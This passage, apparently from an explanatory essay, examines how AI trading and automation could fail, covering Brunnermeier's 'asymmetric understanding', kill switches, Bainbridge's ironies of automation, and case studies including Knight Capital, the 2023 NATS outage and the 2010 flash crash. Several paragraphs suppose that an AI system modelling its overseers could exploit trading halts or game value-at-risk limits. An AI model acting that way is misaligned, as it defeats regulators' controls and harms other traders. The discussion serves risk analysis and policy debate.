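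The FAA's SMART system has at most one of these features. It may contain learned models, but it performs one narrow task, and nothing in the FAA's description suggests that it models its overseers. Someone who fears only advanced AI could consistently see SMART as an ordinary engineering project.

### From asymmetric information to asymmetric understanding

Economists have long studied asymmetric information, where one side of a market knows more than the other. The seller of a used car, for example, knows whether the engine is faulty and the buyer doesn't. But both know what a faulty engine is, so the buyer can hire a mechanic or ask for a warranty. Brunnermeier describes a new problem, asymmetric understanding, in which one party can predict how the other will respond, while the second party's best picture of the first is systematically wrong.

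He defines understanding by whether more knowledge would change the answer to a given question:

‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε

Here M is a person's picture of how something works, M′ is any correct picture with more detail, and i is any change in circumstances that the question covers. The answer is written as a, and ε is the largest error the person can accept. The person understands the matter if the answers from M and M′ are within ε of each other for every M′ and every i.

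By this definition, doctors understood aspirin well enough to prescribe it from 1899, because the explanation of how it worked, which came only in 1971, did not change the prescription. The owners of the bond-trading system did not understand it. They would expect it to cope with rising rates because of its record, but a correct account of what it had learned would lead them to expect the opposite.

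His example of the asymmetry comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where expert commentators took its 37th move for a mistake. The program understood the position better than they did. The asymmetry disappeared once they worked out the purpose of the move. Opacity is therefore necessary for asymmetric understanding, but it isn't enough. An erratic system that nobody can explain understands nothing itself, and when two AI traders cannot predict each other, neither understands more than the other.

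In markets, the asymmetry would make prices harder to interpret. If wheat suddenly becomes more expensive, a trader may infer that someone has heard about a bad harvest. That inference fails if most purchases come from systems whose decisions nobody can explain. Traders who cannot tell why a price is falling are also less willing to buy, so bids disappear from the order book when sellers need them most. Brunnermeier therefore expects markets to become less informative and more erratic.

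Central banks would have a similar problem. AI agents could analyze every speech and decision a bank had published, but the bank could not analyze the agents in the same way. Brunnermeier thinks detailed rules would only give the agents more to exploit, so he recommends simple, strict ones. He also considers separate press conferences for people and machines, but thinks they would help only partly.

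### Why he thinks stopping AI trading is "partly an illusion"

Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening. But a system that can model its overseers may exploit the rule for halting trade. As a price falls toward the threshold that triggers a halt, traders may rush to sell first and so push the price past it. An AI system could strengthen this effect, trigger a halt to trap its rivals, or prepare to profit when trading resumes. He cites no case of an AI system doing any of these things.

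His objection to a kill switch is different because it applies even if the machine isn't cunning. Suppose a market maker has bought £50 million of shares and is about to sell futures to protect itself against a fall. If a regulator turns off all AI trading then, the firm is left with the shares and no protection. When the price drops, its lenders demand more collateral and it has to sell, but the programs that would normally have bought are off as well. Human traders could not replace them, just as cash could not replace electronic payments overnight.

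This argument applies to switching off a whole market. If Knight had stopped its program sooner in 2012, other firms' programs would have gone on trading. A kill switch for one firm can therefore work well even if a switch for all of them would cause a crisis. A firm so large that the market depends on it would fall between these two cases. Such firms may already exist, since six firms won most of the races in London.

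### A market kept for people

Brunnermeier's main remedy is to divide the market into two venues, one for slow, simple orders and one for fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI venue failed, people could go on trading in the slow one, and regulators could temporarily let essential business move there. The split would make a kill switch more credible, because using it would no longer shut down the only market. It would also keep human traders in practice. The drawback is that buyers and sellers would be harder to match in normal times.

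In Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible*, Byron Gilliam compares the proposal to a spare trading floor that his former investment bank kept in South London. The site had computers at least a decade old. The bank maintained it all year, and staff went there once a year to check that they could still trade. Gilliam thinks the whole market may need this kind of insurance.

A spare trading floor is easier to maintain than a spare market, though, because it connects to the same buyers and sellers as the main one. The earlier order book example had bids for 10,000 shares at $99.50 or more. If a human venue had bids for only a tenth as many, someone selling 10,000 shares would run out of buyers at those prices after the first 1,000. The fallback would work only if buyers moved there as quickly as sellers, and Brunnermeier leaves open how to arrange that without losing too much liquidity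 in normal times.

It may also be hard to say who counts as a human trader. In his Jackson Hole response, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, Raghuram Rajan asked whether the contest is between humans and AI or between people who all use AI. A trader who types in whatever an AI model recommends would satisfy a rule that only people may place orders, but would still bring the model's behaviour into the venue meant to exclude it.

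### Are people and old programs any clearer?

Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, also asked whether humans are less prone to misalignment than AI, or easier to explain. Finance has a long history of traders who deceived their employers, and Brunnermeier himself calls rogue traders a precursor of AI agents. Rajan pointed out that finance already has defences for such cases. Lenders demand collateral when they can't tell what a borrower is doing. A lender with £10 million of collateral against a £9 million loan doesn't need to know how the borrower thinks, because the collateral covers the loan. Employers make traders share in losses, and regulators limit how much a firm can borrow.

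These defences depend on measuring risk correctly, and a capable system might exploit errors in the measurement. Many firms limit their value at risk, which can be defined as the loss they expect to exceed in only 5 percent of months. Suppose a system sells insurance against rare crashes, earning £1 million a month in 99 months out of 100 and losing £200 million in the other. Its value at risk shows no loss because the crash happens in fewer than 5 percent of months, but the system loses about £1 million a month on average. A human trader could find the same weakness but might fear dismissal or prosecution. An AI system has no career to lose, as Brunnermeier notes, although its owners could still lose money.

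Large hand-written systems can be opaque too, as the mistaken early explanation of Knight's loss suggests, and Brunnermeier agrees that explainability is a matter of degree. But the fault in Knight's system turned out to be a specific mistake that an engineer could correct, while a fault in a learned system may not be located in any one place. This difference is real but smaller than the contrast between readable rules and unreadable networks suggests.

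Trading firms already have some experience with learned models, so the move to advanced AI may be less abrupt than "differs in kind" implies. They know that a model can fail when the market changes, and they can use that knowledge to test AI agents. However, most of their experience is with models that have narrow jobs, such as forecasting the day's trading volume. These models cannot get around their limits and have no representation of the people who oversee them.

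Some advanced systems might be easier to question than old code. A language model can produce an explanation of its decision in plain English, which the selling program of 2010 could not. Brunnermeier warns that this explanation is just more output and may not describe what caused the decision, so people have to test it. If an agent's explanation for selling bonds is that inflation was high, a tester can give it the same information with only the inflation figure lowered. If it still sells, the explanation was at best incomplete. Supervisors haven't solved this problem. At a central bankers' meeting in Portugal in July, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund called the difficulty of explaining AI agents' lending decisions a key challenge, according to CNA's *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet*.

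Perhaps regulators can manage without understanding each trader. Aldridge recounts a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder with programs that made random bids, restricted only from trading at a loss. The programs' market matched buyers with sellers almost as efficiently as one with human traders. She concludes that a market's efficiency comes mostly from its rules, and that good rules will matter even more when the traders are opaque. The experiment suggests that a market can work well with opaque traders, but random programs never look for weaknesses in the rules, as Brunnermeier fears AI will.

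Reuters' *At Jackson Hole, global central bankers glimpse dystopian AI future* (2026) reported that central bankers were more concerned with the near-term effects of AI. Susan Collins, president of the Boston Federal Reserve, said that papers framing "stark alternatives" can help the discussion. Rajan praised the paper for raising the concerns, but doubted that asymmetric understanding would make an already complicated world qualitatively different, and said that policy changes need more experience and debate. If Brunnermeier is right, waiting for that experience carries a risk, because a human market would be much harder to set up once few people remembered how to trade in one.

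## Can people step in before the harm is done?

Traders who stop trading gradually forget how to do it, as does anyone whose work a machine takes over. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examines what this means for emergencies, mainly in industrial plants but with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator therefore has an arbitrary collection of jobs, including the hardest one, taking over when the machine fails.

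### Why taking over is hard

An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. But manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched a machine for a long time may perform like a beginner when it breaks down. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills that their operators had learned by hand and that later operators would never acquire.

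An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond suddenly to an alarm hasn't had time to do this and must act on very little information.

Monitoring the machine is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making people write down readings doesn't help much, because they can copy numbers without paying attention to them. And if a firm installed a machine because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, people can't check each decision as the machine makes it and can only judge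 whether the results look acceptable.

In trading, it can be difficult even to notice a fault in time to step in. Baxter and Cartlidge describe a laboratory market from 2012 in which people traded alongside simple programs. A bug made the programs trade at prices far from the market's natural level, but the researchers did not notice until they analysed the results afterwards.

Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast a process can go wrong and what it costs to stop it. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If people can safely leave the process alone for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening. A failure that takes only seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. Some processes, such as flying an aircraft,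 cannot be shut down, so they have to be kept stable.

Three large failures show how long people have taken to step in. We can compare them by when the first sign of trouble appeared, when someone found the cause, when the system stopped, and how much harm it had done by then.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The most authoritative account of Knight's loss is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator. The trouble began in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller pieces and sent them to exchanges.

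The router had a function called Power Peg, which originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. From then on, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

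In 2012 Knight wrote new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The programmers reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing it was safe only if the new code had replaced the old on every server. Knight copied the new code to its servers over several days, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

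At 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, one of Knight's systems began sending staff automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. These emails were the first sign of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth began sending orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled but did not pass this on to the router. In trying to fill 212 orders, the router made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. The trades involved more than 397 million shares in 154 companies.

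When the market opened, senior staff saw a large holding building up in one of the firm's accounts. They could not quickly tell where the trades came from because the account collected them from several sources. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alarm, did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to a system that could block orders. In 45 minutes, the firm bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. That total of $6.65 billion averages almost $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic limit would have taken effect within a second, before anyone could have read the number on the screen.

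Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural thing to try since the trouble had started on the code's first day. This made things worse, because orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg as well.

Knight's staff could have stopped the losses without finding the cause, by disconnecting the router once they knew it was sending unwanted orders. But Knight had no procedures for this kind of incident, and the SEC found that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight handled about 10 percent of American share trading, so disconnecting a router was a serious step for a technician to take without instructions.

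The SEC's order replaces the early theory that Knight had released its test software, because SEC investigators traced the fault inside Knight's own systems. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

Knight lost more than $460 million and agreed to pay a $12 million penalty for breaking a rule that was already in force (SEC, 2013). In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10 percent, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

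Ten months earlier, in October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market reopened. The loss was a warning, but Knight corrected that system without asking whether others could also send mistaken orders.

### British flight planning, 28 August 2023

In the British failure, the software stopped almost at once, and people took hours to restart it. NATS, the company that controls aircraft en route over Britain, published an investigation. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, appointed a panel that produced the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The two reports largely agree about what happened.

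The flight was going from Los Angeles to Paris, and its plan broke no rules. The software's job was to find the part of the route in British airspace and send it to controllers. It went wrong as follows:

1. The airline's plan included a waypoint called DVL, which stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
2. Eurocontrol converted the plan to a European format and added more waypoints. One of them was Deauville in northern France, which is also called DVL.
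3. The British software correctly identified a waypoint called APSOV as the place where the flight would enter British airspace.
4. It then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected the first two candidates, SITET and ETRAT, because Eurocontrol had added them.
5. The next candidate was Deauville. The software found "DVL" in the original plan and accepted it, although there the name meant Devil's Lake.
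6. The flight now seemed to leave British airspace in North Dakota, long before it entered. The software could not resolve this, so it disconnected itself to avoid sending false information to controllers.

A backup system took over immediately. It had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software, received the same flight plan and shut down for the same reason. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. This kind of backup protects against a broken machine, but not against a mistake in the program that both machines run.

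More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a name with another, and NATS had asked the supplier for software that could handle duplicates. The supplier's programmers left out the necessary step by mistake. The original 2018 version would still have detected that the result made no sense and passed the plan to a person. When the supplier rewrote much of the software in 2021, it left out that check as well. NATS discovered this only in tests in June 2024, after its own investigation and the independent panel's had finished.

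NATS maintains that shutting down was the safest response, because the software could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. The panel disagreed and said the design should have allowed the system to set the faulty plan aside and carry on. The panel has the better argument, at least for the backup, because even the supplier accepted, with hindsight, that the backup should never have received data that had just shut down the main system.

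### Why the repair took six hours

The failure set off an alarm at 08:32, and engineers on site tried restarting the software at 08:59. Restarting could not work because the faulty plan was still at the front of a queue in another computer. Each time the two systems reconnected, that computer sent the plan again and the processing system shut down again. The engineers had stopped new messages from coming in but did not know that this one was still in the queue.

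It was a public holiday, so the engineer with more detailed knowledge of the system was on call at home. Staff at the site first contacted him at 09:06. He tried to help remotely, but a full restart had to be done in person. At 10:12 he and the duty manager agreed that he should come in, and he arrived at 11:47 after travelling through heavy traffic. He then led several full restarts, all of which failed because the plan was still in the queue.

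NATS contacted its most specialised engineer at 11:53 and the supplier at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. The supplier understood how the two computers exchanged messages, and by 12:58 it had told staff how to isolate the faulty plan. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, after testing.

Suppose NATS had also called the supplier at 09:06. If the rest had gone as it did that afternoon, with 19 minutes to isolate the plan and 89 to test and restart the system, processing would have resumed at 10:54, six minutes before the first limits on flights took effect at 11:00. This estimate is optimistic, because the supplier said the engineers' earlier work had helped it rule out several causes quickly. But it suggests that most of the delay came from calling each level of support only after the one below had run out of ideas.

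In the meantime, staff entered flight plans by hand at seven terminals. They could process about 60 an hour, while the software typically handled 700 to 800 in a busy hour. The controllers' system held four hours of data, but the data became less accurate as flights changed routes and times. NATS therefore limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, 60 at 12:30 and 30 at 13:00. It lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

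More practice at typing would not have closed this gap, because Bainbridge's remedy of keeping people in practice works only if enough of them are available to do the job. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 extra staff to process 80 percent of the normal load by hand, at a cost of £10.75 million a year, and that they would make more errors than the software. The panel accepted that hiring them wasn't worthwhile.

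About three-quarters of the planned flights operated that day. The regulator estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by over three hours, and the rest had shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million to airlines. Nobody reported a safety incident resulting from the failure.

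Some of the harm came from slow warnings. Engineers knew about the failure within seconds, but the formal notice of restrictions went out to airlines and airports at 10:45, more than two hours later. One group of regional airports learned of it from BBC News. Airlines told the panel that an earlier warning would have let them prepare, while NATS worried that warning them about every possible problem would cause unnecessary disruption.

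### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

A winter storm spread across the United States from 21 December 2022 and disrupted Denver and Chicago, where many Southwest crews were based. Most airlines recovered within a few days, but Southwest's problems got worse after the weather improved, and there was no single hidden error to find. Southwest cancelled about 16,900 flights and disrupted the travel of more than 2 million people.

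Southwest's crews often fly through a chain of cities instead of going out from a hub and back. If the airline cancels the second flight in a chain of five, the crew and aircraft are in the wrong place for the other three. Southwest's recovery software could reassign crews to flights that had not yet left, but executives later explained that it had not been built to fix past assignments. As cancellations accumulated, the airline's records no longer matched where its crews were. Pilots and flight attendants had to phone in their locations, some waiting for hours, and schedulers matched crews to flights by hand.

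Invented figures show why the schedulers could not catch up. Suppose the storm upsets 400 crew assignments an hour and the schedulers can repair 300. After ten hours, 1,000 are waiting, and a scheduler starting on the next one has information more than three hours old. By then the crew may have reached its legal limit on working hours, or the airline may have cancelled the flight. If a third of the repairs fail for such reasons, only 200 an hour succeed, and the backlog grows twice as fast.

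Suppose the weather improves and only 250 assignments go wrong each hour. The schedulers could easily have handled that at the start. But as long as they complete only 200 successful repairs an hour, the backlog grows by 50 every hour. Extra effort helps only if they can make repairs before their information goes out of date.

Southwest recovered by giving the schedulers less to do. On 26 December it announced that it would fly only about a third of its schedule for several days. In the example, that would reduce new problems to about 83 an hour, so the backlog would shrink by 117 an hour. The airline returned to nearly normal service on 30 December.

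Bainbridge's point that operators need to know the current state of the system applies here more than her point that they lose skill. The schedulers knew how to assign crews by hand, but they couldn't do it without knowing where the crews were.

### Comparing the three failures

| | Knight Capital | British flight planning | Southwest Airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | Unread emails 89 minutes before trading began | An alarm within seconds | Storm forecasts before the first cancellations |
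| Cause found | Unknown, but staff were still searching while the router traded | Faulty plan isolated after 4 hours 26 minutes | No single hidden cause, and the backlog was visible as it grew |
| System stopped | About 45 minutes after trading began | About 20 seconds after the plan arrived, by the software itself | Schedule cut on 26 December, five days after the storm began |
| Harm | More than $460 million lost by the firm, and distorted prices for others | More than 700,000 passengers affected, at a cost of £75–100 million | About 16,900 flights cancelled and more than 2 million passengers affected |

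The harm at Knight grew for as long as the program ran, so being able to stop it was vital. In Britain the harm grew while the program was off, so people needed to get it working again, and being able to stop it was little use. At Southwest, people were doing the work themselves but could not do it fast enough.

Anyone at Knight who read the warning emails in the 89 minutes before the router began trading could have prevented the loss, which supports the view that these are ordinary risks. But once the router was trading, a person had little chance of stopping it before the loss was large, so the simple remedy was an advance check or an automatic limit.

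These cases also give too gloomy an impression, because people rarely write long reports about faults caught in time. At NATS, engineers usually step in early enough. It has about 270 systems and deals with technical problems every day, but by its own count only two caused delays in the first ten months of 2023.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that specialists too often treat variation in how people work as a fault to eliminate, though few of their own solutions would succeed without it. The British failure supports this. Off-duty staff came in and picked out flights that could safely leave despite the restrictions. But Knight's staff also improvised, and their guess activated the faulty code on seven more servers. Improvising was safer in Britain because the failed system had already stopped.

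### When pilots should follow the machine

Sometimes a person has no time to decide. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft were heading for the same point at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working two positions alone, and maintenance had taken his main telephone lines and part of his warning system out of service. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend.

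Seconds later, collision warning systems on the two aircraft told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. These systems exchange signals so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The cargo crew descended as instructed, but the Russian crew obeyed the controller and also descended. The aircraft collided little more than half a minute later, killing all 71 people on both aircraft.

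The controller did not know what instructions the collision warning systems had given the pilots. The rules at the time were also inconsistent about whether pilots should follow the warning system or the controller, even though two Japanese airliners had nearly collided after a similar conflict in January 2001. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets worldwide standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow the warning system even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

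This agrees with Bainbridge's advice about failures that take only seconds, although the pilots still carry out the manoeuvre. Deferring to the machine works because it has one narrow task, current information about both aircraft and a way to coordinate them. It also works only if everyone follows the same rule, since two crews can each act reasonably and still choose the same direction. Überlingen is therefore no reason to defer to a system like SMART, whose suggestions people have time to question.

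### What counts as a safe stop

A safe stop keeps harm from growing quickly while people work out what went wrong. In flight planning, this usually means keeping aircraft on the ground, which was the main reason the British failure caused so much inconvenience but no reported danger.

Even this stop takes preparation, because European flow managers can delay departures from Europe and some neighbouring regions but not from elsewhere, and they cannot hold an aircraft that has already taken off. In August 2023 NATS therefore prioritised updating the plans of aircraft in the air. It also had to restrict departures well before its stored data ran out, because many flights take hours to reach British airspace. Even when aircraft are safe from collision, the disruption causes other harm. Aircraft and crews end up in the wrong places, and some passengers were still waiting to get home at the end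 of that week.

A trading firm can't pause as safely as an airline can by keeping its planes on the ground. If the firm stops its program, no new orders go out, but it still holds the positions the program has already taken. The five-second pause of 2010 stopped everyone in that futures market, but when only one firm stops, its rivals can keep trading, so the value of its positions keeps changing.

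When Knight's router stopped, the firm owned $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and had sold short $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it would have to buy back. If the whole market had fallen by 1 percent, Knight would have lost $35 million on the first group and gained $31.5 million on the second, for a net loss of $3.5 million. But if the shares it had bought had fallen by 1 percent and the shares it had sold had risen by 1 percent, it would have lost $66.5 million. That was the greater danger, because Knight's buying had helped push some prices up and its selling had helped push others down, and those prices could easily move back.

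The final loss was about 7 percent of the total position. A firm in this situation can keep its holdings and hope that prices improve, or close them quickly and risk moving prices further against itself. It can also sell futures on the whole market to protect against a general fall, but Knight's two groups of stocks already offset most of that risk. Knight could remove the remaining risk, which was in 154 individual companies, only by trading again.

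## Do sound systems stay sound together?

Knight's loss began with a fault in its own software, but a market can also break down when nearly every program in it does what its owner intended. The most often cited example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The regulators' staffs reported no bug in the program that sold the 75,000 E-mini contracts, and its owner had an ordinary reason to sell.

### The crash minute by minute

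The CFTC and SEC staffs reconstructed the afternoon in their 2010 report. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote that account in *The Flash Crash* and add detail from the exchange's confidential trading records, which they could use because they worked for the CFTC. All times are New York time.

Traders were nervous before the sale began. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) blamed worsening economic news from Europe. At 2:00, the E-mini was already 1.8 percent below the previous day's close, according to preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010).

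At 2:32 a mutual fund company started the selling program. Euromoney's *Securities trading* notes that the press identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the program was guided only by a target of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume.

At first there were enough buyers. Some were investors who wanted to hold the contracts. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought the futures and sold the matching shares or index funds, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. High-frequency traders bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes, then began selling them, largely to one another, in what regulators called "hot potato" trading. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the total volume, while their combined holding changed by only about 200 contracts.

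By 2:45:28 the price had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 it was almost back to its 2:32 level.

Individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Many firms' programs had stopped trading, so there were few bids to match the sell orders. Some of the sell orders were stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. A few shares traded at a cent because the only bids left were placeholders, which market makers had entered to meet a requirement to quote prices and never expected anyone to accept. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 to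 a cent and recovered within minutes.

That evening, according to the SEC, the exchanges agreed to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60 percent away from the last price at or before 2:40. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* gives the final count as 20,761 trades in 326 securities. Preliminary figures show about 7.1 million trades in those 20 minutes, so the exchanges cancelled roughly 3 in every 1,000.

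The cut-off made a large difference to people on either side of it. If a share had traded at $40 at 2:40, someone who sold it for $16 got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 lost $23 for good.

### How a sale can speed itself up

The program based its pace of selling on trading volume, which its own sales and subsequent resales increased. A simple model with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be.

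Suppose everyone else trades 20,000 contracts a minute, and other traders resell each contract from the program k times within the minute. Every contract the program sells then adds 1 + k to the volume, so:

sales next minute = 0.09 × (20,000 + (1 + k) × sales this minute)

If the rate settles down, sales are the same in both minutes, which gives:

steady sales per minute = 1,800 / (1 − 0.09(1 + k))

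| Resales per contract (k) | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 5 | Steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 1,962 | 1,977 | 1,978 | about 1,980 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 2,772 | 3,297 | 3,733 | about 3,910 |
| 12 | 1,800 | 3,906 | 6,370 | 12,626 | none |

The program takes about 38 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts if none are resold, and about 20 if each is resold five times. If each is resold more than about 10 times, every contract sold creates more than 11 contracts of volume, and 9 percent of that is at least one more contract to sell in the next minute. Sales then keep accelerating until the program has nothing left to sell.

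The model leaves out changes in other people's volume, which rose that day for reasons unrelated to the program, and in the number of resales, which varies from second to second. A resale is also a purchase, so more volume doesn't by itself mean a lower price. Prices fall when sellers run out of buyers willing to hold what they are selling, and the model doesn't include such buyers.

The program's rule set no price limit. The owner could have added one, for example 2 percent below the price at 2:32. The program would then have stopped partway down and been able to continue once the market recovered, less than half an hour later. But if prices had kept falling, the limit would have left the fund unprotected in the decline it feared. A person selling by hand would have had to weigh the risk of selling at a bad price against the risk of staying unprotected as the price fell. The trader had come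 closer to this in an earlier sale of the same size, which, according to the staff report, took more than five hours and combined manual trading with programs that took account of price, time and volume.

In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly concluded that the cause was an inopportune trade rather than anything systemic. In his account, the trader used a "fire-and-forget algorithm" and could not know how few buyers there were. On this view, the case is an example of badly specified goals.

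### Who or what caused it

CME Group, which owns the exchange, denied that the sale was to blame. In a response reproduced by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the company called the sale a legitimate hedge and noted that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's 5.7 million. In CME's testimony to the Senate, Duffy (2010) had already maintained that the company's markets functioned properly and that the best bid and ask were only one price step apart for most of the hour.

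Neither figure is very reassuring. The spread can be narrow even when hardly any contracts are on offer at the best prices. And the sale's share of volume looks small partly because other traders traded the same contracts among themselves so many times.

A better comparison uses data from Kirilenko and colleagues, who sorted the 15,422 accounts that traded that day into groups, including one of traders who mostly bought over the day and one of traders who mostly sold. During the 13-minute fall, the sellers sold a net 83,599 contracts and the buyers bought a net 49,665. That left a gap of about 34,000 contracts for traders who did not want to hold them for long. The program sold about 35,000 in the same period, enough to account for the whole gap. But the other sellers together sold even more, so one could equally blame the gap on them.

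The program's selling after the pause also counts against a simple explanation. It still had 40,000 contracts to sell. FOW reported that the regulators were examining a firm that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51, which fits the timing of this sale. If those were the program's trades, it sold about 2,700 contracts a minute while the price was falling and about 7,000 a minute while it was rising. Its selling could therefore overwhelm the market only while buyers were scarce.

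High-frequency traders were the other main suspects. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts and found that their combined holding rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts on any day, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In the later journal version, the researchers report that these traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. They conclude that the traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading as they usually did.

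Suppose only 100 contracts are left at the best bid of 1,000 points. The fastest firms see that the price is about to drop, sell those 100 before slower traders can, and place new bids at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back a quarter of a point lower and share a profit of $1,250. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 34 percent of all sales to waiting buyers, but 55 percent of the last 100 such sales before a price fell. On a calm day this makes the price change a few milliseconds sooner. In a falling market it uses up bids when they are most needed, and slower market makers, who keep losing on such trades, become less willing to hold contracts.

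The evidence for that last step is weak. High-frequency traders made only 39 percent of the last 100 sales on 6 May, a smaller share than on the calm days, because other traders were doing more of the same thing. The researchers could not measure the cost to market makers because the CFTC ended academic access to the data after their first results came out. They admit that others will probably never be able to check their findings. Their work also doesn't independently confirm the official account, since the staff report drew on an early version of their paper.

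Eric Hunsader, the head of the market data firm Nanex, called the fund's program a red herring. He told Euromoney that one trader had bought 3,000 of its contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, breaking through ten levels of bids. Shares and index funds then had to reprice at once, and the flood of data overwhelmed the systems that process it. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, defended the official findings. Hunsader's theory could explain a sudden drop, but not why the price had already been falling for minutes or why so few bids were left.

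Five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders you intend to cancel, to mislead other traders. His program kept large sell orders a few steps above the best ask and moved them whenever the price moved, so that nobody would accept them. According to the CFTC, these orders were worth up to $200 million on the day of the crash and made up at least a fifth of the sell orders in the book. Programs that read the order book could treat them as real selling pressure.

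Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. A judge later sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention. His plea did not establish that he caused the crash, and the CFTC alleged only that he contributed to it. He had used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and according to the agency's timeline, he had switched the program off by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall.

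Chilton said in 2010 that "there was no one culprit", and that judgment has held up fairly well. A very large sale hit a market with few willing buyers, and fast traders made the fall steeper. Nobody can rerun the afternoon to find out which of these were necessary for the crash. Sarao's false signals also make the crash a less clear example of harm from sound systems.

### Many firms with the same trades

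A clearer example happened three years earlier and much more slowly. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares with statistical models lost large sums, although the stock market as a whole moved much less. Such funds buy shares that their models rate highly and bet against an equal value of other shares, so a general rise or fall should hardly affect them.

The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo investigated this in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* They could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple, similar strategy on real prices. Each day it bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and bet against the best-performing ones. It lost 1.16 percent on Tuesday, 2.83 percent on Wednesday and 2.86 percent on Thursday, then gained 5.92 percent on Friday.

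Khandani and Lo think one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and closing its bets against other shares raised the prices of ones they had bet against too. Those funds lost money even though nothing had happened to the companies. Their rules for limiting losses required them to sell too, which hurt the remaining funds.

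These strategies earn little per trade, so funds borrow to enlarge the results. If borrowing multiplied each day's result by four, a fund following the simulated strategy would have lost about 25 percent by Thursday evening. Holding on through Friday would have reduced the loss to about 7 percent for the four days, but a fund whose loss limit required it to sell everything on Thursday would have missed that recovery.

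Khandani and Lo present this as a hypothesis, but Friday's rebound supports it, because bad news about so many companies would be unlikely to reverse in a day. Spreading their money over hundreds of shares protected the funds against trouble at any one company, but not against other funds with the same models. That concern has returned now that firms may share AI models. The losses took days to spread, so the failure did not depend on speed.

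### Price jumps that people cannot see

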